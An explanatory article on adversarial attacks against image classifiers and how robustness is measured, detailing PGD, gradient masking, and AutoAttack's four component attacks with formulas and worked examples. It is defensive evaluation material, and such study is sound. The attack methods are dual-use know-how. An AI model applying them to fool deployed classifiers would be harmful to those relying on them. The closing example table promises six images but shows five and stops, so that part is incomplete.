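# Ensemble adversarial attacks and the measurement of robustness in image classifiers

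## What is an adversarial attack, and how is a classifier's robustness measured?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial attack is a method for changing the picture slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels it but a person would notice little or no difference. The changed picture is called an adversarial example, and the change itself is called the perturbation. People study these attacks partly because spammers and malware authors have a reason to make classifiers err. They also use attacks to measure how a classifier performs in the worst case, since ordinary testing measures its average performance.

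Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while perturbations about a sixteenth the size, chosen to raise the network's error, reduced accuracy to 0%. Some images built to fool one network also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data.

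### Threat models and the size of a perturbation

A claim of robustness is meaningless without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do, because any classifier fails if the attacker can change the image without limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) explains how to write one. The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The paper recommends assuming a white-box attacker, who knows the whole system, including its weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. The reasoning comes from cryptography, where a design does not count as safe if its safety depends on nobody knowing how it works.

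A perturbation budget ε usually limits how far the attacker may change an image, as measured by a chosen norm. Here each pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and the perturbation δ is a list of the changes to each value. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry in absolute size, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

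*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, gives the customary budgets. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still treats 8/255 as the most common choice on CIFAR.

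These are small changes. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of eight levels, about 3% of the range, and 4/255 allows half that. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels with three values each). Spread evenly across them, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a shift of only a little over two levels per value, though the attacker could instead use all of it to move one value halfway across the range. By comparison, moving every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74. Robust accuracies under the two kinds of budget therefore measure different things and are not directly comparable.

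Researchers choose the budgets so that the correct label stays the same everywhere inside them, but the choice is also partly one of convenience. Real attackers can rotate a picture, recolour it or stick something on the object, and norms don't account for these changes. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend norm-bounded tests, arguing that a classifier that fails them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. This is a good reason to take failures seriously, but it gives much less assurance about classifiers that pass.

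### Searching for the worst case

With the threat model fixed, evaluating robustness on one picture becomes a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $y$ is its correct label, $f$ is the classifier, and $p$ is either ∞ or 2. $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct answer. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to $y$. The attacker wants the classifier to give a wrong label, but whether a label is wrong is a yes-or-no quantity with no slope to follow, so the attacker uses the loss, which has one.

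The standard way to climb that slope is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the main test of robustness. (The name says "descent" although the attack goes uphill on the loss.) For an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

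where $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ records, for each pixel value, how the loss would respond to a small increase. Training a network uses gradients too, but there the weights move and the pictures stay fixed, whereas here it is the other way round. The sign function throws away the gradient's size and keeps its direction, so that every value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly the step size $\eta$. $P_S$ is the projection that gives the method its name. $S$ is the allowed region, and the projection pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the region; implementations also keep values between 0 and 1. Under an ℓ2 budget the attack rescales the gradient to unit length instead of taking signs, and the projection shortens any perturbation that has grown longer than ε.

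The attacker typically starts from a random point in $S$ and may repeat the attack from several such points. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original picture.

### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that papers now report it alongside clean accuracy, the share labeled correctly without any attack. Many papers instead report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of images on which the attack succeeds, but they differ on which images and which successes they count.

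Researchers would like to know a classifier's true robust accuracy, the share of images for which no allowed perturbation causes a misclassification. Computing it exactly is NP-hard for norm-bounded perturbations even on single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues point out, which makes it impractical for networks of useful size. Researchers therefore run attacks instead. If an attack finds an adversarial example, that proves a weakness, and anyone can check it by feeding the example to the classifier. If the attack finds none, there may be none, or the attack may have missed one, and the result doesn't show which. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

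The bound can be loose. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, then attacked it at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The network was the same each time, so the lower figures under PGD reflect a better search. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that became the standard test, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group from 47.04% to 44.04%.

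Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make the same argument formally in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They define a model's adversarial risk as its average loss when every input is the worst one allowed. Testing with a particular attack gives a lower figure, and they call the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack. In ordinary testing, a test set gives an unbiased estimate of average error, and more images make the estimate more precise. More images also reduce the sampling noise when testing under attack, but only a better attack reduces the obscurity.

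Certification methods can give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no allowed perturbation changes the label on a given image. For one MNIST model at ε = 0.3, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 93.96% with AutoAttack, and the proven lower bound was 93.32%, so the true value lies between the two. The gap is usually larger, and certified bounds often fall far below the attack results, especially for networks that were not trained with certification in mind.

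### Gradient masking and the broken defenses

Robust accuracy can overstate a classifier's robustness because the attack is weak or because the defense disables the attack. Gradient masking is a property of a defense that makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then moves in unhelpful directions or not at all, so robust accuracy looks high even though other search methods can still find inputs that the classifier mislabels.

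Thermometer encoding, a defense from 2018, shows the mechanism. It turned each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, like the column of a thermometer. A slight change in the pixel usually leaves the string unchanged, so an attack has no gradient to follow. The defense's designers tested it with an attack suited to the encoding and measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reduced accuracy to 0% by keeping the encoding when computing the classifier's output but replacing it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

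They traced this kind of masking to several causes. Some defenses contain steps with no usable derivative. Others draw new random numbers on each run, so the gradient from one run is misleading about the rest. Still others chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes on its way back to the pixels. Nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and seven of them relied on masking. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The two defenses they did not defeat were both forms of training on adversarial examples.

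New defenses kept being broken even after testing improved. By 2020 nearly all new defense papers included adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defense, whereas in 2017 almost none had. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen recent defenses they tested from the main conferences, using techniques that were already well known. The original tests had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without rethinking it for the new one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle of new defenses and adaptive attacks that break them.

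Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masking, including a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, a gradient-free attack that beats PGD, and an attack with unlimited budget that still fails on some images. The last is the easiest to recognise, because an attacker with ε = 255/255 can replace the picture with any other, so robust accuracy has to be 0%. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting ballots, robust accuracy was still 16% under one iterative attack at that budget. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list does not cover every case, so a defense can pass the check and its score can still be due to masking. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), researchers have found masking even in TRADES, a well-established method of robust training, under certain settings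 of batch size and learning rate.

### Two families of defense

Adversarial training trains a classifier on adversarial examples. In each round, an attack such as PGD finds perturbations that raise the loss, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower it. Classifiers trained this way have remained more robust under adaptive attack than those protected by most other defenses. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists the drawbacks as lower clean accuracy, poor scaling to large models, and little protection outside the threat model used in training.

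A purification defense can leave the classifier unchanged and instead process the image first, typically with a generative model trained on clean images, to try to remove the perturbation. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) say the main advantage is not having to choose in advance which attack to train against. The robustness of purifiers is hard to measure because many of them combine randomness with long chains of computation. PixelDefend, an early example, had 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 according to its designers, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% with an approximate gradient.

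### Two meanings of "ensemble attack"

The phrase "ensemble attack" has two different meanings in the literature. One is an attack ensemble, such as AutoAttack, which runs several attack algorithms on the same model and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Evaluators, who normally have full access to the model, use attack ensembles to measure the tightest upper bound they can on its robust accuracy.

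In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target model, so they build an adversarial example using other models, called surrogates, and apply it to the target unchanged. A surrogate-model ensemble uses several surrogates, though it may use only one attack algorithm, to build a single example that fools them all. Attackers use several because an example built on one model often fails on others. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran an iterative version of FGSM on a single surrogate, the convolutional network ResNet-50, with a large perturbation budget of 16/255. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of images against ResNet-50 itself, 36.5% against another convolutional network, VGG-16, and 7.5% against a vision transformer, which has a different architecture.

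A low transfer rate does not show that the target is robust to white-box attacks. Uesato and colleagues describe a defended model whose accuracy hardly changed on transferred examples, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

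## What does AutoAttack combine, and how does each part work?

AutoAttack runs four attacks one after another. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that sets its own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other raises the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) also uses gradients, but searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack works by trial and error, using the classifier's output scores instead of gradients.

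Croce and Hein wanted a test that needed no tuning. Many defenses had looked robust because their designers ran PGD with a badly chosen step size or an unsuitable loss, and this continued despite published guidelines on careful testing. With AutoAttack, the evaluator supplies the model, the images, the norm and the perturbation budget ε, and the code sets every other parameter.

### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses the same step size η at every iteration. If η is too large, the attack jumps over good points, and if it is too small, the attack may stay close to the start. The best value differs from model to model. Croce and Hein also found that the loss under ordinary PGD levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, which gives no better results in the end. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of how strong a PGD attack is.

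APGD starts with a very large step, η = 2ε, and halves it when progress stalls. Under an ℓ∞ budget, a step of 2ε can carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other, so the early iterations roam over the whole allowed region and the later ones refine the best point found. Each iteration computes

$$z^{(k+1)} = P_S\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)})\big)\Big)$$

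$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + (1-\alpha)\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\Big)$$

where $L(x)$ is short for the loss at picture $x$. The point $z^{(k+1)}$ is where an ordinary PGD step would land. APGD goes only part of the way there and adds a share of its previous move (this is momentum), which keeps some of the earlier direction while the steps are large. The constant α is 0.75, so the new move is three quarters of the PGD step plus one quarter of the previous move. Under an ℓ2 budget, the rescaled gradient replaces the sign, as in PGD.

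For example, suppose one colour value has a budget of 8 levels, so η is 16. The last iteration moved the value from 0 to +2 relative to the original picture, and the gradient now points down. The PGD step would take it to −14, and the projection would bring it back to −8, a move of −10. APGD applies three quarters of this move (−7.5) and a quarter of the previous one (+0.5), so the value ends at −5.

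APGD reviews its step size only at certain iterations, called checkpoints. The first is at iteration 0, and the next comes after a share $d_1 = 0.22$ of the budget of $N$ iterations. The later intervals $d_j$ and the checkpoints $w_j$ follow from

$$d_{j+1} = \max(d_j - 0.03,\; 0.06), \qquad w_j = \lceil (d_1 + \dots + d_j)\,N \rceil$$

Each interval is 3% of the budget shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 iterations, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 iterations long, which puts the checkpoints at 0, 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one after 0, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

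- Fewer than a fraction ρ = 0.75 of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

The condition on the highest loss detects searches that cycle. A search can raise the loss a little in three steps out of four and lose all of that gain in the fourth, so most of its steps count as improvements even though it makes no overall progress.

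After APGD halves the step size, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Smaller steps make the search more local, so it makes sense to start from the best point found. The table covers a run of 100 iterations, and its last column shows the step size if APGD halves it at every checkpoint, which is the fastest it can shrink.

| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Rises in loss needed to avoid a halving | Step size if always halved |
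|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | ε |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | ε/2 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | ε/4 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | ε/8 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | ε/16 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | ε/32 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | ε/64 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | ε/128 |

The checkpoints are set as fractions of the iteration budget, so a run of 40 iterations differs from the first 40 iterations of a run of 100. The shorter run reaches its first checkpoint at iteration 9 and narrows the search much sooner. Croce and Hein compared budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations and found that with a larger budget the loss rose more slowly but ended higher.

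### Why cross-entropy fails when logits are large

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the label is the class with the highest one. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$. The probability of class $i$ is $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, so cross-entropy for the correct class $y$ is $-\log p_y$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the logit $z_i$ with respect to the picture, the gradient of the loss is

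$$\sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,g_i \;-\; (1-p_y)\,g_y$$

Each term is weighted by either $1-p_y$ or the probability of a wrong class. These weights are all close to zero when the classifier is almost certain of the correct label.

Suppose a classifier gives four classes logits of 10, 8, 5 and 1, and the first class is correct. Then $p_y$ is 0.876, and the weight $1-p_y$ is 0.124. Multiplying all the classifier's logits by ten gives 100, 80, 50 and 10. This doesn't change the order of the classes for any picture, so the classifier assigns the same labels and has the same adversarial examples. But $1-p_y$ falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Although the gradients of the logits are ten times larger, the gradient of the loss is about six million times smaller.

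This matters to an ℓ∞ attack only because of rounding, since the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so it rounds a probability of 0.999999998 to 1, and $1-p_y$ becomes exactly 0. If the logits grow by another factor of ten, the largest wrong-class probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small to store. All the weights are then zero, so PGD does not move.

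*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes a defense of this kind, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 trained with a new loss and no adversarial training. PGD on cross-entropy left its robust accuracy at 90.2%. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, which does not change the predicted labels, the same attack reduced robust accuracy to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%.

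### The Difference of Logits Ratio loss

The DLR loss avoids the problem by dividing one difference of logits by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here $m$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$ are all the logits in order from largest to smallest. In the example, the loss is (8 − 10)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. With the logits multiplied by ten, it is still (80 − 100)/(100 − 50) = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive factor, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change the loss. The two classifiers therefore have the same loss and gradient at every picture.

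For a correctly classified picture, DLR lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only when the classifier gives a wrong label. The denominator has to use the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the fraction would equal −1 for every correctly classified picture, and the attack would have no slope to follow. The denominator also steers the search toward pictures where the runner-up class is close to the correct one and well ahead of the third, since these pictures are close to being misclassified.

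Carlini and Wagner proposed an older loss, usually called the CW loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. This is also the numerator of DLR. It contains no exponentials, so confident predictions don't make its gradient vanish, but it still depends on scale, so it goes from −2 to −20 in the example. Croce and Hein note that a defense could in principle exploit this dependence with an extreme rescaling.

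They tested all three losses on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. On each model they ran APGD and six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum), always with 100 iterations and five restarts. The PGD version that was most often the strongest used momentum and a step size of ε/4, and the table shows its average robust accuracy beside APGD's. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

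| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD | Models where APGD beat all six PGD versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The automatic step size gives APGD a modest advantage over PGD of one or two percentage points on average, even though PGD's step size was chosen after seeing the results. APGD did worse mainly on models where the extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these defenses distort the loss so badly that following the gradient helps little, and that PGD with huge steps does better because it behaves more like a random search.

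Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowers the average by 5.5 points, but a few models account for much of this. One of the 43, the ResNet-110 with the oversized logits, contributes about two of those points by itself, because APGD leaves it at 85.58% accuracy with cross-entropy and below 1% with DLR. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, cross-entropy was the stronger loss, leaving 44.56% accuracy against about 46% with DLR. DLR therefore mostly guards against severe failures, and AutoAttack keeps cross-entropy as well. The CW loss does nearly as well as DLR on average, but on individual models it was up to 21% worse and never more than 5% better. For models trained for ℓ2 robustness, the choice of loss made hardly any difference.

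Another option is to keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits before computing it. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) build on a loss that divides all logits by the gap between the two largest. In the example, this gives 5, 4, 2.5 and 0.5 whatever the original scale, and the weight $1-p_y$ is 0.32, well above zero. They then derive the scaling factor that minimises the rounding error, and report stronger attacks than with cross-entropy, CW or DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They object that DLR ignores most of the logits and so may lose useful information.

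### Nine target classes

The standard version of AutoAttack uses DLR in a targeted form, which pushes the picture toward one particular wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)}$$

In the example, the denominator is 10 − (5 + 1)/2 = 7. The loss is −2/7 when the target is the class with logit 8, −5/7 for the class with logit 5, and −9/7 for the class with logit 1. The denominator averages the third and fourth logits because, if it were $s_1 - s_3$ and the target were the third-ranked class, the ratio would again be constant.

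APGD separately targets each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. That covers every wrong class in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but fewer than 1% of them in ImageNet, which has 1,000. The number of targets is limited to nine to save running time, since each additional target adds another 100 iterations.

The first release of AutoAttack used untargeted DLR and untargeted FAB. Targeted versions replaced them in August 2020 because they scale to datasets with many classes and are faster and more accurate, according to the code's documentation, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020). In the published comparison, targeted APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted APGD with DLR in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The targeted attack used nine runs per image and the untargeted attack used five, so extra computation may explain part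 of the difference. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually stronger.

When there are many classes, an attack that targets only the nine incorrect classes with the highest logits can miss one that would have worked. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) shows two ImageNet images on which all of AutoAttack fails, although APGD succeeds when it targets the class with the 18th-highest logit in one case and the 52nd-highest in the other. Success depends on how quickly a perturbation can close the gap between the target's logit and the correct class's logit, as well as on the size of that gap.

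The DLR loss uses three logits and its targeted form uses four, so they need at least three and four classes respectively, as *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) points out. For classifiers with only two classes, marked and unmarked ballot ovals, *Busting the Paper Ballot* drops the denominator from DLR, which leaves the CW loss, and reports that this loss works as expected.

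### FAB: the shortest way across the boundary

APGD tries to maximize the loss within a fixed perturbation budget, while FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. One run of FAB therefore gives the robust accuracy at every budget, because an image counts as broken at ε if the smallest perturbation FAB found for it is no larger than ε.

The attack works with the decision boundary, the set of pictures where the correct class $c$ and some wrong class have equal logits. In a neural network this boundary is curved, but close to the current point a flat surface (a hyperplane) approximates it. One iteration of the original, untargeted attack runs as follows:

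1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current point. For each wrong class $l$, estimate the distance to the boundary as $d_l = |z_l - z_c| \,/\, \lVert \nabla z_l - \nabla z_c \rVert_q$, and choose the class with the smallest distance. For an ℓ2 budget, $q$ is 2. For an ℓ∞ budget, $q$ is 1, which means adding up the absolute values of the entries.
2. Find the nearest point on that class's flat boundary to the current point, and also the nearest point to the original picture, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1.
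3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, after pushing each slightly past the boundary. The one nearest the original picture gets weight $a = \min\{d/(d + d_{\text{orig}}),\, 0.1\}$, where $d$ and $d_{\text{orig}}$ are the distances to the boundary from the current point and from the original picture.
4. If the classifier now gives a wrong label, save the point if it is the closest one so far to the original picture, and go 10% of the way back toward the original before the next iteration.

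The distance in step 1 is the gap between the logits divided by the rate at which a small perturbation can close it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein used a cap of 0.1 in step 3 and a push of 5% past the boundary.

For example, take an image with two pixel values, (0.2, 0.5), under an ℓ2 budget. Suppose the search has reached (0.5, 0.7), where the correct class leads by 0.5 and the difference of the gradients is (5, 0). The boundary is then 0.5/5 = 0.1 away, at a first value of 0.6. The nearest boundary points are (0.6, 0.7) for the current point and (0.6, 0.5) for the original, which is 0.4 from the boundary. The ratio 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) is 0.2, so $a$ is capped at 0.1. With the 5% push, the new point is (0.6065, 0.68), which is just across the boundary and has a second value slightly closer to the original 0.5. The perturbation now has length 0.44, while the shortest possible has length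 0.40 if the boundary is flat. FAB then steps back to about (0.566, 0.662) and repeats.

An older attack, DeepFool, uses the same flat approximation but moves only to the boundary point nearest the current one and stops at the first wrong label. It is fast, but its perturbations are larger than necessary. FAB also pulls toward the original picture and steps back, which lets it move along the boundary toward that picture and find smaller perturbations. After the last iteration, FAB makes three quick adjustments along the line between its best point and the original picture to get as close to the boundary as possible.

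Scaling the logits has no effect on FAB, because the scaling factor appears in both the gap and the speed and cancels. FAB reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-110 with oversized logits to 0.3% without any rescaling. Croce and Hein also compared FAB with PGD on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets each, with 100 restarts for both attacks. Average robust accuracy was 45.47% under FAB and 46.07% under PGD for ℓ∞, and 35.57% and 44.94% for ℓ2. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger under both norms. FAB had a clear advantage only for ℓ2, and part of that advantage came from an MNIST model on which gradient masking disables PGD.

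AutoAttack uses a targeted version of FAB that skips the choice of class in step 1. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at each iteration, which takes too much time and memory with 1,000 classes. The targeted version targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn and computes only the boundary between that class and the correct one. Any wrong label counts as a success, even if it is not the target.

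This change makes the choice of targets worse, because the distance in step 1 is a better guide to the easiest target than the logit alone. If one wrong class trails by 2 with a speed of 1, and another trails by 6 with a speed of 6, the second has a much lower logit but is half as far away, at a distance of 1 instead of 2. Melamed and colleagues calculate this distance once, on the original picture, for the 100 classes with the highest logits, and then run APGD on the nine nearest. On the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models they tested, this broke every picture that AutoAttack broke and a few more, and on ImageNet it took about a fifth of the time.

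### Square Attack: random search without gradients

Square Attack needs only the scores that the classifier gives each class, so masking the gradients does not stop it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, based it on random search, a method from the 1960s. The attack tries random changes to the image and keeps only those that lower the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means the classifier has given a wrong label.

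Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack begins by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe it shifts red, green and blue by +ε or −ε at random. An iteration then goes like this:

1. Look up the side length $h$ of the square for this iteration.
2. Choose a random position for an $h \times h$ square in the picture.
3. For each colour channel, choose +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every pixel in the square.
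4. Project the result back into the allowed region.
5. Run the classifier. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the new picture. Otherwise go back to the old one.

The change is 2ε, twice the budget, so that it can move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Adding −2ε to a perturbation of +ε gives −ε, while adding +2ε leaves it at +ε after the projection in step 4. After each proposal, every perturbation in the square is therefore +ε or −ε, with the same sign across the square for each colour, except where the resulting pixel value would leave the range from 0 to 1. Successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually have this form, so the attack saves queries by not trying values in between.

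The squares shrink over time, much as the step size does in APGD. If $p$ is the share of the picture to change and $w$ is the picture's width in pixels, then the square's side $h$ is $\sqrt{p\,w^2}$ rounded to a whole number. AutoAttack starts with $p$ = 0.8 and halves it after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 iterations. On a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide, the sides are 29, 20, 14, 10, 7, 5 and 4 pixels. The schedule comes from a version with 10,000 queries. That version also halves $p$ at 6,000 and 8,000, but AutoAttack stops at 5,000.

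Square changes work well against convolutional networks because the early layers of these networks pass small square filters over the picture. A filter responds most strongly when the change covers all of it, and a square fully covers more filter positions than any other shape with the same number of pixels. With 36 pixels, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 positions of a 3 × 3 filter, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, a 3 × 12 rectangle contains 10, and scattered pixels may contain none.

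Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices by attacking an ordinary ImageNet network on 1,000 pictures with ε = 0.05. The attack needed 73 queries on average when it changed squares with one sign per colour, and 401 when it changed the same number of pixels in random places, each with its own sign. Starting from stripes instead of random noise cut the median from 26 queries to 11. On VGG-16, another undefended network, the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the pictures where the attack succeeded.

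Square Attack has to work differently under an ℓ2 constraint, because a larger change in one part of the image leaves less room for change elsewhere. It picks two square windows, sets the perturbation in one to zero, and uses the freed norm in the other, keeping the total norm at the limit.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can succeed where misleading gradients weaken PGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed this on an MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained for ℓ∞ robustness, using ℓ2 perturbations of norm at most 2.5. PGD with 100 random restarts left a robust accuracy of 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%. On most robust models without gradient masking, though, Square Attack is the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks, because it has to search by trial and error instead of following gradients.

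### Settings, order and the rule for counting

AutoAttack runs the attacks in the table from top to bottom. The last two columns show how many times each attack runs the network forward, to get its output, and backward, to get a gradient, for an image that survives every attack. Melamed and colleagues worked out these counts.

| Attack | Standard setting | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
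| APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted | 1 run of 100 iterations | 100 | 100 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 9 targets, 100 iterations each | 900 | 900 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 targets, 100 iterations each | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |

Before the attacks begin, the code discards the pictures that the classifier already gets wrong. Each attack then works only on the pictures that have survived so far. Since one success is enough to break a picture, the robust accuracy over $N$ test pictures is

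$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{a}) = y_i\big]$$

where $x_i^a$ is the version of picture $i$ that attack $a$ produces, with the unchanged picture included as one of the versions. The bracket equals 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so a single wrong label brings the picture's contribution down to 0. The rule works picture by picture, and the result can be lower than the robust accuracy under any one of the attacks. The order makes no difference to the result, apart from chance in the random parts. It does affect the cost, which is why the cheap attacks come first.

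A picture that survives takes 9,727 passes in total, and Square Attack accounts for just over half of them. *Less is More?*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, measured the attacks' running times and success rates on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. On one adversarially trained network under an ℓ∞ budget, the two APGD attacks took 556 seconds and reached a success rate of 32.2%. The full ensemble took 2,449 seconds and reached the same rate. Results on two other adversarially trained networks were almost the same. On a fourth network, whose defense relies on masking, the APGD attacks reached 75.6%, FAB added nothing, and Square Attack raised the rate to 86.5%. For an ordinary adversarially trained model, then, most of the running time goes into checking for masking that probably isn't there, but an evaluator can't know that beforehand.

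The code also offers a longer version, AutoAttack+, which adds untargeted attacks with five restarts, and a separate version for defenses that use randomness. Researchers also modify the ensemble. The experiments in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omit FAB because it was ineffective on the models tested, cut the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, and use a quarter of the test images. *SDM* (2026) proposes a replacement for APGD. On its own, the new attack is on average 0.25% weaker than AutoAttack but uses only 15–20% of the computation. Replacing APGD with it makes the ensemble 0.41% stronger.

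Scores from these variants are still upper bounds on true robust accuracy, but they are not interchangeable with standard AutoAttack scores. Under the counting rule, leaving out an attack can never lower a model's score, so a model tested with three attacks has a small advantage over one tested with all four.

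## Why does combining attacks measure robustness better than one attack?

Croce and Hein give two reasons why an ensemble of different kinds of attack can do better than any of its members. First, an attack that usually works well can fail almost completely on a particular model where another kind of attack still succeeds. Second, two attacks that leave a model with the same robust accuracy may have broken different images, so together they break more images than either does alone.

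An invented example has both effects. Three attacks run on the same six images, all of which the classifier labels correctly beforehand.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | survives | survives | broken |
| 2 | broken | broken | survives | broken |
| 3 | broken | broken | survives | broken |
| 4 | survives | broken | survives | broken |
| 5 | survives | survives | survives | survives |
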